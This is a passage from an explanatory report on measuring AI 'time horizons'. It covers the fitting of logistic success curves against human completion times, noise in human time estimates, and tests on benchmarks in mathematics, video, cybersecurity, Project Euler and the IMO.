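| 10 | 0.62 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 17.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 3.25 | 107 | 17.4 | 1.7 |

Between the first row and the last, the typical human time rises 12-fold, but the 50% horizon rises 40-fold. The change in slope accounts for the rest of the increase. In every row, the curve gives GPT-5.4 a success rate of about 94% on a problem of typical length, so the horizon is much longer than the typical human time. The curve falls from 94% to 50% over 3.4 doublings of human time when the odds factor is 2.3, and over five doublings when it is 1.7.

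The choice of solvers can change how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has a longer horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro when human times come from the fastest five solvers (3.4 hours versus 2.6), but a shorter one when they come from the fastest fifty (37.5 hours versus 44.9). With five solvers, the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 still runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours, because only three or four of the 50 problems take people longer than the horizon.

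Holmes and Schmitt chose the five fastest times as a compromise. The single fastest time is very noisy, while a larger group includes people who started hours or days after the problem appeared, and their delay counts as solving time. The five fastest solvers may be different people on each problem. If at least five strong solvers start each problem promptly and work without a break, the fastest times understate what a fixed panel of strong solvers would need, so the horizons are lower bounds. Holmes and Schmitt call this condition a substantial assumption.

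The leaderboard also lets people submit wrong answers without an explicit penalty and try again, whereas most of the AI models had to commit to one final answer per attempt. Some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, especially on the newest problems, which would make their times shorter than those of unaided people and make the AI horizons look shorter too.

### Random error

Random error in human times flattens an AI's success curve, even when the errors are as likely to lengthen a time as to shorten it. Suppose half of a set of tasks truly take one hour and half take four, and an AI succeeds on 80% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 and 1, so they halve with each doubling of time. Now suppose the person recording the times records a quarter of the tasks in each group as the other length. The AI's success rate is then 72.5% on tasks recorded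 as one hour and 57.5% on those recorded as four. Its odds now fall by a factor of 1.4 per doubling instead of 2, although its results on the tasks haven't changed.

The flatter curve also raises the estimated horizon at 50% success from its true value of four hours to 7.5 hours, and lowers the estimate at 80% success from one hour to 25 minutes. Random error therefore makes the estimated 50% horizon too long for a model that already succeeds on most of the tasks, and makes its estimated horizon at high reliability too short.

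According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of single baseliners' times in METR's data are within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR approximates by the average of several baseliners. For researchers' estimates, the 80% range is a factor of four. Averaging several baseliners' times reduces the error, but this isn't possible for an estimate made by only one researcher. The errors can even put tasks in the wrong order. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, in METR's data, the easy version of a task its author wrote has a time of 18 hours and the hard version has a time of 10 hours.

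The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because a large upward error can put a task among the longest. When METR capped all times at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. METR also added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. By that method, correcting for the error would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut between zero and 60%. The same models' 80% horizons might rise by about 20%.

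The flattening matters most for the survey by Mertens and colleagues, in which workers judged AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. A single worker supplied the human time for each task, nearly always after reading five AI answers to it. An impressive or useless answer could have influenced the time the worker gave. Mertens and colleagues found the same results when they dropped the workers who gave times before seeing any answers, but those workers made up only 0.6% of the data, so dropping them barely tests whether the answers influenced the times.

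Mertens and colleagues fitted a slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase in human time, a factor of 1.08 per doubling. They put METR's slope at −1.08, a factor of 1.4 per doubling. (METR's own horizons imply about 1.8, perhaps because METR fits each model separately.) To test whether error in the workers' times could explain the gap, they started from METR's slope and added random error to the reported times until the slope flattened to −0.27. This happened when half of the times were wrong by more than a factor of 5.5. They consider such large errors implausible, but accept that smaller ones may have flattened their curve somewhat.

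The test probably understates the problem, because the reported times already contain any errors the workers made. The middle 80% of the reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours, a fiftyfold range. Adding a median error of 5.5 times would stretch that range to more than a thousandfold. If error instead accounts for part of the existing range, a smaller error has the same effect on the slope. As a rough rule, error multiplies a slope by the fraction of the variance in log time that reflects true differences between tasks. By that rule, a median error of only about 2.4 times would shrink the slope from −1.08 to −0.27.

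That is close to the median error in METR's researchers' estimates, which METR's figures imply is about a factor of two. If the workers were as accurate as those researchers, the survey's true slope would be about −0.5, a factor of 1.2 per doubling. For the factor to reach 1.4, the middle 80% of tasks would have to differ only about sevenfold in true length, which seems too narrow a range for work drawn from across the economy. Random error therefore probably makes the slope for occupational tasks look flatter than it is, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference from software.

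### Estimates by language models

Language models can estimate human times for thousands of tasks at little cost. *BRIDGE* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for such estimates to compare with its main method, which predicts human time from AI models' performance. Each prompt contained the task, background such as the software project or competition it came from, and calibration anchors, which are reference points covering the expected range of difficulty. The model had to give a single estimate of how many minutes an expert would need and justify it.

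Human times inferred from AI success rates or estimated by a model are not fully independent of AI performance. If researchers infer the times from how often models succeed, they cannot then use them to test whether human time predicts AI success, because the relationship is built in. Asking a model for an estimate avoids this direct circularity, but the model may give a long estimate because the task looks difficult to it. The curve of AI success against human time would then look steeper than it would with recorded human times.

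It is also unclear whose time a model estimates. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own runtime, includes estimates by two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, of how long people would need. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by about 3%, whereas among real people, familiarity with the code alone changed the time by a factor of five to 18. For one task, the two models estimated that a person would need 240,000 and 250,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

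Researchers can test a model's estimates of human times on tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, as long as the model has not seen the times. They can compare its accuracy with that of METR's researchers, who had 80% of their estimates within a factor of four. A model could match that in software and still do worse on legal briefs or research proofs, where there are few recorded times to anchor its estimates or reveal its errors.

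## Tests of the success curve on benchmarks outside software

METR extended its method to other fields in the July 2025 study that supplied the AIME and LiveCodeBench times in the previous section. It ran almost no new experiments and used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times and find public scores for many leading models. The study covers contest mathematics, science questions, programming contests, computer use, video understanding and Tesla's driver-assistance software. In mathematics, science and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR reported "exponential or super-exponential growth trends everywhere we look".

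The study's horizons are out of date. Its best software horizon was about 100 minutes, and by March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The slopes are of more lasting interest because they show whether a horizon is meaningful in a given field, but METR could measure them for only some of the benchmarks.

### Fitting a curve to published scores

METR's original method requires a record of which tasks each model passed, but public leaderboards usually give only percentages. Some give a separate percentage for each level of difficulty, as LiveCodeBench does for easy, medium and hard problems. For these, METR chose the horizon *h* and slope β that made the observed scores most likely. For multiple-choice questions it also included the chance of guessing right, so the curve levels off at that chance instead of falling to zero.

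A single overall score cannot determine both *h* and β, so when METR had only that score, it assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and solved for the horizon that would produce the score. The result depends heavily on the assumed β. If every task on a benchmark takes people ten minutes and a model scores 80%, the model's horizon is 50 minutes with a β of 0.6, 24 minutes with a β of 1.1, and nearly eight hours with a β of 0.25.

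METR tested this shortcut on benchmarks where it had fuller data. On its own software suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original method's, and usually within 25%. This is a weak test because the assumed slope came from the same suite. On LiveCodeBench, which has a much steeper slope, the shortcut made o4-mini's horizon look much longer than those of earlier models, but the scores by difficulty showed that it was only somewhat longer.

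A critic of METR's chart recovered the same exponential trend for the software tasks using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7. This method gives two models with the same overall accuracy the same horizon, even if one fails the short tasks and passes the long ones while the other does the opposite. Growth in horizons calculated from overall scores is therefore not evidence that human time predicts which tasks AI fails.

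### The rule for leaving benchmarks out

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a β below 0.25, because it judged the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. At a β of 0.25, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1.28. This limit is lenient, since a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.25 has an 80% horizon of about two and a half minutes, compared with 24 minutes at a β of 0.6.

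The rule narrows the claim that horizons grow exponentially everywhere, because METR counted growth only on benchmarks where human time predicted success or where METR assumed it did. The claim does not cover fields where human time fails to predict success. It could still be right about the benchmarks METR counted, and the rule does not obviously exaggerate growth on them. If anything, the rule removes the fastest growth, because the same gain in score lengthens a horizon more when the curve is flat.

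A more serious problem is that METR could apply the rule only where it had measured a slope. It assumed a slope for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench, so they could not fail the test. The first item on METR's list of possible follow-up experiments is to get task-level results for these four and check whether human time predicts success on them. OSWorld and WebArena are the study's two computer-use benchmarks, so the finding that computer-use horizons are short but growing at the usual rate depends on a slope taken from software. For Tesla's software, METR converted the distance between driver interventions into minutes and assumed a constant rate of failure, which fixes the shape of the curve in advance.

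The choice of benchmarks also limits the claim. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test. It suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. In Mertens and colleagues' survey of occupational tasks, the odds of success fell by a factor of only 1.08 each time human completion time doubled. A benchmark with that slope would not have passed METR's rule.

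### Steep, fading and flat slopes

LiveCodeBench has the steepest slope that METR reports. Its hard problems take people five times as long as its easy ones, but they would have to take 40 times as long for the slope to match that of METR's software tasks. This implies that the odds of success on LiveCodeBench fall by a factor of about 4 with each doubling of human time, against 1.8 for METR's own tasks. METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder for reasons other than length. If so, human time predicts failure well on LiveCodeBench because it rises along with some other source of difficulty, and accumulating errors explain little of the relationship.

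GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. METR took the average of two experts' time estimates as the human time for each question. Human time seemed to predict success strongly for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored low, but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored high. METR warns that the pattern is noisy because the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of times. METR kept GPQA Diamond in the study but omitted a few individual results with a slope (β) below 0.25. Models close to the top score are the most likely to be omitted, so the trend may lack its most recent points.

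A measured slope can vanish near the top score even if human time still predicts a model's real mistakes. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions, short and long alike, have a wrong answer key. With a correct key, a weak model would score 90% on the short questions and 70% on those that take people four times as long, and a strong model would score 99% and 96%. For both, the odds of success would fall by a factor of about 2 each time human time doubles. When the faulty questions count as failures, the measured factor is 1.7 for the weak model and 1.2 for the strong one, which is below METR's limit. The strong model's factor drops more because the faulty questions outnumber its real mistakes. METR proposed an item-response analysis of GPQA Diamond to find out whether such errors explain o3-mini's long horizon and low β there.

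On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, the success curve was already too flat for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The model answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last one minute and 45 minutes, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.15 each time video length doubles. METR calculated that the model's success rate would not drop below 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, and excluded the benchmark.

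Long videos may contain much footage irrelevant to the question, so METR looked at CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, which reduces the odds of success by a factor of about 1.03. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, which includes zero. METR attributes this result to the questions staying about the same length however long the video is, so a longer video does not add steps that the model must get right.

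For these video results, METR used the length of the video in place of human completion time, but a person who can skip through an hour of footage may answer a question about it in a few minutes. METR could not find recorded human times for these questions and accepts that such times might predict AI success better. The study's clearest failures therefore come from tests that used a poor substitute for human time. The same is true of SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where METR used the price of each job instead.

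### How a logistic fit goes wrong

The cases above and METR's later checks show at least five ways in which a fitted horizon can mislead.

| Problem | How to spot it | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Flat slope | The odds factor per doubling is below about 1.3 | Small gains in score become large gains in horizon |
| Success that rises with human time in places | Success rates in bands of human time go up and down | The curve may cross 50% at a length where the model does much better or worse |
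| Saturation | The best models have flatter slopes than weaker ones on the same tasks | The best models' horizons become very long or impossible to estimate |
| Narrow range of human times | The longest tasks are only a few times longer than the shortest, and the slope has a wide interval | The horizon is mostly noise |
| Extrapolation | The horizon is longer than the longest task | The horizon depends on the assumed curve |

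Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing two models' success rates at each model's horizon. If the rates are close at both, the longer horizon represents little progress. If one model's horizon is ten times as long as another's and the odds factor is 1.8, the stronger model succeeds on 88% of tasks at the weaker model's horizon, where the weaker model succeeds on half. At the Video-MME factor of 1.15, the stronger model succeeds on only 61%.

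Nguyen and Fithian apply this idea to a whole benchmark with two diagnostic plots. The first shows latent difficulty against human time, with a reference line on which difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log time. At that slope, human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. The second shows every model's predicted success rate at fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines for two times run close together, human time does not distinguish the difficulty of those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian add that a benchmark can fail both checks and still rank models well by latent difficulty, as long as nobody converts the ranking into hours.

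A logistic curve can only fall, so it hides any stretch where success rises with time. On LongVideoBench, which has videos from eight seconds to an hour, models usually score lower on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds. Fitting a more flexible curve as well can reveal such rises. When METR did this for Claude Opus 4.6, with methods including a rolling average and local regression, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

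When a benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of human completion times, even accurate scores give only a rough estimate of the slope, β. For example, a model might solve two thirds of 50 easy problems and one third of 50 hard ones that take people five times as long. Its odds of success then fall by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling of human time, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.6. The low end is at the edge of METR's exclusion rule, and the high end is well above METR's software slope. If the hard problems took people a thousand times as long as the easy ones, the same sampling error in the scores would give an interval for β less than a quarter as wide.

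Extrapolation has become harder to avoid since 2025. METR estimates that a typical hard LiveCodeBench problem takes a person 40 minutes. If a model's horizon in programming contests matched Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in software, it would be 18 times as long as that. METR acknowledged in 2025 that many of its horizons were already outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

### How a few tasks can move a horizon

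Even where the slope is steep enough, the horizon may depend on a handful of tasks. METR's first software suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range through which the leading models' horizons moved in 2025. Critics of the chart pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours. A logistic curve cannot stay near 60% and then drop to zero, so the fit ran below the model's actual success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The critics said most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were hacking exercises. If so, weakness at hacking would have looked like a limit on the length of tasks the model could do.

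Failures on very short tasks distort the curve in a different way. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Opus 4.6 also had few tasks beyond its horizon to pull the curve back down, so the flatter curve fitted to the original results crossed 50% at a longer task length.

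The fitting procedure also affects the slope. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistaken penalty on steep slopes, which had made every curve slightly too flat. Zhao, using a different procedure on METR's first data release, got slopes equivalent to an odds factor of 2.1 for o3 and 2.2 for GPT-5, somewhat above the 1.8 that METR's averages imply. METR's formula has only two parameters, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's estimated success rate on easy ones. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), an improvement on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

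The estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. METR has published about 15% of its enlarged suite. When METR dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

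METR's published intervals include this uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, writes in the note on limitations that he does not know whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half.

The trend over several years is more robust than any one horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged suite, gives the same doubling time of 196 days as the first suite, although it reuses the old estimates for models before 2023. The link between human time and success also remains without the very short SWAA tasks. One reader of the original paper refitted METR's line without them and found that the average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2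 in the full set. Human time explained 51% of the variation, down from 83%, as expected when the range of times shrinks. This was a quick check with code written by an AI model, but it suggests that the slope in software does not depend on comparing one-second tasks with day-long ones.

### Success curves in cybersecurity

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies METR's method to hacking, which METR's suite covers only in part. Its five benchmarks contain tasks with human completion times from half a second to 25 hours. The shortest tasks are single commands, and the longest are competition challenges in which a team must break into a system or crack a cipher to find a hidden string. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's software figure, and horizons had doubled about every five months.

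Human time seems to predict success in this data. Peters reports a pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40 for the models' curves. This statistic measures how much better a curve predicts success than a single average success rate would. If task times have a standard deviation of four to five doublings, which would be plausible for so wide a range, this fit implies that the odds of success fall by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 each time the task time doubles. Human time would then predict success in hacking much as it does in other software work.

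Two features of the study could make the slope look steeper than it is. Peters is a software engineer and estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model, which may have given longer times to tasks that look hard to AI. Peters also stopped each model after 15 or 25 tool calls on the competition challenges, a limit that most affects tasks that need many steps. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) also lists among its "clear limitations" that each model had only one attempt per task.

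Only one of the five benchmarks had recorded times, and these were from the first team to solve each challenge. Peters agrees that they may be much shorter than a typical expert's time, and that this may explain part of the gap between the horizons in hacking and software. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on a task.

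Three hours is 30 times Peters's six minutes, and only part of that difference is due to progress. o4-mini, the best model in Peters's study, was released ten months before Opus 4.6. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus reports for the period since 2024, horizons would have grown three- to fourfold in those ten months. Unless progress was much faster, differences in the tasks, the human times and the models' budgets account for most of the gap.

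The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also fits time horizons to hacking tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defends human times as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. Recorded times are objective in that they don't depend on which AI models researchers test, but they can still predict AI failure poorly. AISI also acknowledges that it fits its trend to only a few models, though its estimated doubling time for the period before Anthropic's Mythos model stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

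## Mathematics problems with recorded solve times

Few mathematics benchmarks record how long people take, so METR's human times for the AIME depend largely on one former contestant's estimates. Project Euler did publish the times of its fastest solvers until 2026. In the results Holmes and Schmitt analysed, human time predicts AI success well, and every model's odds of success fall faster with each doubling of human time than on METR's software tasks.

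### Fifty problems and 3,840 attempts

The AI results come from a testing project that *MathArena* (2025) introduced. It runs models on contest problems as they appear, which lowers the risk that the models saw the solutions in training. Its Project Euler data cover 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, with 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, sometimes inside an agent program that splits up the problem, retries, or gets feedback on its answers. Models outside the agent programs could run code up to 200 times before answering. Holmes and Schmitt left one configuration out of their analysis because MathArena had tested it only on seven problems that the other models had failed.

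The human times come from the five fastest solvers of each problem. *Some Reflections on Solving Every Project Euler Problem* describes these solvers as extremely smart and eager for each new problem, which supports the assumption that they start promptly. Release times probably add some noise, because Project Euler (2026) scheduled its problems for late 2026 three hours later in the day each week, so a different group of strong solvers is awake for each release.

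### The success curve

Holmes and Schmitt fitted METR's logistic curve to each model. The curve's slope can be calculated from the model's 80% and 50% horizons, the human solve times at which its fitted success rate is 80% and 50%. For GPT-5.4, these are 1.35 and 4.28 hours, which are 1.66 doublings apart. Its odds of success fall fourfold between them, from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling of solve time divides the odds by 4^(1/1.66), or 2.3. The table gives the same calculation for seven models.

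| Model | Problems attempted | Problems with at least half of attempts correct | Horizon at 80% success (hours) | Horizon at 50% success (hours) | Odds factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 47 | 1.35 | 4.28 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 41 | 1.27 | 3.38 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 46 | 1.30 | 2.57 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 38 | 0.74 | 1.82 | 2.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 49 | 31 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 5.5 |
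| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 23 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Among the 17 models for which Holmes and Schmitt give horizons without an agent program, GPT-5.4 has the flattest curve, and the median factor is about 4, compared with about 1.8 on METR's software tasks. Even with the fifty fastest solvers' times, GPT-5.4's factor is 1.7, above METR's threshold of 1.28 for excluding a benchmark.

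The evidence is least certain for the strongest models because few problems took humans longer than the models' 50% horizons. The 90% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Weaker models provide better evidence because more of the problems are hard for them. GLM 5.1 got fewer than half of its attempts right on 18 of 49 problems, and its 50% horizon of 43 minutes has many problems on either side. DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half right on 20 of 43 problems. Both have steeper curves than GPT-5.4, so the link between human time and AI failure does not depend on the few hardest problems.

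The best 50% horizon rose from 0.09 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 4.28 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, doubling about every 75 days. Because the curves are steep, this growth required large gains in success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15% of its attempts right and GPT-5.4 got 89%, although GPT-5.4 also attempted later problems. Agent programs also lengthen horizons. GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours alone and 1.44 hours inside one such program, though the tests also differed in other ways, such as the number of attempts.

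### Exponential decay

Holmes and Schmitt also tested whether success rates fall exponentially with human time, as in Ord's half-life model. Ord later abandoned that model for software tasks. They sorted each AI model's problems by human time, divided them into six equal groups, and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' average success rates. The median R², the share of variation the fit explains, was 0.92 across 22 configurations.

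For GPT-5.4, R² was 0.994 and the half-life was 4.1 hours, close to the logistic horizon. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, the ratio that a constant risk of failure per hour implies. The fit was much worse for GPT-5 (R² = 0.65) and GPT-5.1 (R² = 0.47), and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain why.

These R² values overstate how well human time predicts success on any single problem. Averaging about eight problems per group hides most of the differences between problems that take people equally long. When Holmes and Schmitt divided GPT-5.4's problems into seven or eight groups instead of six, R² fell below 0.9. They also dropped groups in which a model had no successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fits for some weak models omit the groups those models always failed.

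A high R² also leaves the shape of the curve uncertain. For GLM 5.1, the exponential fit has an R² of 0.97 and a half-life of 0.68 hours, which gives an 80% horizon of 0.22 hours, while the logistic fit to the same results gives 0.41 hours. For GPT-5.4, the two curves agree up to about four hours but give success rates of 7% and 17% on a 16-hour problem. The logistic curves avoid the problem with grouping because Holmes and Schmitt fitted them to each problem's record of successes and failures. Their steep slopes are therefore better evidence than the R² values that human time measures difficulty.

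Human solve time may predict model failure on Project Euler because models tend to miss the ideas that people are slow to find. An exponential fit might instead suggest that models fail because small errors build up over a long chain of steps. Holmes and Schmitt doubt that this explanation fits Project Euler, where a solver usually needs to find one mathematical reduction and little can go wrong afterwards. They find it more natural for proofs with many comparable steps.

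### Do machines scale worse than people?

The study began with a proposal that Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, made at a workshop in September 2025. He suggested that the time AI needs to find a proof grows much faster with the proof's length than the time a mathematician needs, so AI could be far faster on short proofs but slower on long ones. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers (2017) had argued that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades, and had studied how mathematicians reduce the number of possibilities they must consider.

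Holmes and Schmitt turned this into a formula:

t_machine = a · t_human^b

The constant *a* reflects the machine's greater speed at simple operations. If *b* is above 1, the resources the machine needs grow faster than human time, as Gowers proposed. With *b* at 2, a problem that takes people ten times as long would require 100 times the machine resources.

A simple model of search might explain *b*. Suppose a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of size A, so a blind search has about A^N strings to check. Good judgement reduces this to A^(pN), where a smaller *p* means the searcher rules out more strings in advance. Then *b* is the machine's *p* divided by the human *p*. For example, if *p* is 0.1 for people and 0.2 for machines, *b* is 2.

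Holmes and Schmitt measured the machine's work on a problem as the number of tokens it generated across all attempts, divided by the number of correct answers. Including failed attempts matters because a typical failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a typical successful one.

The results went against the proposal. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of 25 configurations, including GPT-5.4 (0.64), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.72) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47), whose 90% intervals lay entirely below 1. With an exponent of 0.64, a model uses about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. All five configurations with an exponent above 1 used agent programs, and one of those estimates is based on only four problems.

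This does not show that models search more efficiently than people, because the analysis includes only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts. For GPT-5.4, the exponent *b* rises from 0.51 to 0.64 to 0.75 as the minimum success rate is lowered from 75% to 50% to 25%, which adds harder problems. A problem that a model never solves has no finite cost per correct answer, so the exponent measures how cost grows only on problems the model can solve, while Gowers's proposal also concerns problems it cannot.

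Random error in the human times also lowers *b*, for the same reason that it flattens a success curve. If all the scatter around the fitted line came from such errors, the true exponent would be *b* divided by R², which is 1.2 for GPT-5.4, 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the scatter must come from the models, so the true exponents are probably lower than these, but the first two could still be slightly above 1.

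Models may also spend many tokens checking easy answers. Suppose a model always spends 20,000 tokens on checking, and solving takes 10,000 tokens for an easy problem and 100,000 for one that takes people ten times as long. The total then rises fourfold instead of tenfold, and *b* is 0.6 even though the tokens spent on solving grew in proportion to human time. Holmes and Schmitt list this among several possible explanations, including that models are quicker at writing the program than at finding the mathematical idea.

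Gowers has since raised his assessment of the models, describing a "fairly large revision" in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) after ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced PhD-level research in about an hour.

### Did the fastest solvers use AI?

Some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, which could both shorten the recorded times and create the link between human time and AI success. Suppose every problem takes unaided people an hour, and AI can solve half of the problems. If some members use AI to answer that half in ten minutes, the recorded times will be ten minutes for those problems and an hour for the rest. Recorded time would then predict AI success perfectly, even though every problem takes unaided people equally long.

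In July 2026, ten days after the date on the Holmes and Schmitt paper, Project Euler explained that it had removed its lists of fastest solvers because the data were "increasingly polluted with cheats and members using genAI". It had also found that the times were biased for certain types of problem. It now rates difficulty with three other measures, including one based on which members have solved a problem, and it warned that the ratings of some problems would rise or fall sharply. So even for people, the rated difficulty of some problems depends on the measure used.

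GPT-5 attempted only the first 28 problems, which Project Euler published between May and November 2025, and its odds of success fell by a factor of 2.9 per doubling of solve time. Solvers had weaker AI models to help them on those problems than on the later ones, so AI use seems unlikely to explain the whole relationship, though it may have steepened the curves. A cleaner test would time a fixed group of strong solvers without AI.

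### Problems that olympiad contestants rarely solve

Olympiads offer another check because their contestants work under supervision. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, sets three problems on each of two days and allows four and a half hours a day. It awards up to seven points per problem but does not record how long contestants spend on each one. Researchers can therefore use the results to test whether AI misses the problems that people rarely solve. These overlap with the problems that take longest, since a contestant who needs six hours for a problem will run out of time.

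In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and failed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the unsolved problem hardest, at 50, and the five solved ones between 5 and 25. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the results don't show where in that range the models would start to fail.

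Results from models that were publicly available before the contest matched the human ratings less closely. None of these models solved problem 1 in MathArena's test, although Chen rated it easiest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which he rated 25, in one of its four attempts. In problem 1, a person can see geometrically that removing a line along one edge of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution states this in one sentence, while the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Reversals also happen among harder problems. AlphaProof, Google's earlier system for formal proofs, solved a problem rated 40 but failed one rated 35.

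The 2026 contest gives a fuller comparison, because many models have attempted it and few solved every problem. The table shows the share of available points that people and models won on each problem. The contestants are 24 students from four teams. The scores for Singapore, Australia and Switzerland come from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), and the British scores come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The scores for the eight models come from *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. The last column shows the official score of an NVIDIA system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

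| Problem | 24 contestants | Eight models | NVIDIA's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 47% | 54% | 7 of 7 |
| 3 | 18% | 52% | 1 of 7 |
| 4 | 88% | 91% | 7 of 7 |
| 5 | 79% | 93% | 7 of 7 |
| 6 | 22% | 48% | 1 of 7 |

The order of difficulty is nearly the same for people and models. The only differences are that problems 4 and 5 swap places, as do problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's system also lost points only on the two problems that contestants found hardest. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which tests an agent program, gives full marks only to complete proofs. None of its 18 runs by models below the frontier solved problem 3, while Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

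Cline's test has several weaknesses. It covers only six problems, counts each model's best score from several attempts, and uses AI models as graders. Moshkov and colleagues found that AI graders gave too much credit to their system's proofs of problems 3 and 6, but not to its other proofs. If Cline's graders made the same mistake, the models did worse than reported on the problems that people found hardest, and the match with human difficulty is closer than it appears. The four teams are also stronger than average. Problems 2 and 5 are about equally hard for a typical contestant but very different for AI. Cline gives the median contestant one point on problem 2 and two on problem 5, while only two of its eight models got full marks on problem 2 and seven did on problem 5.

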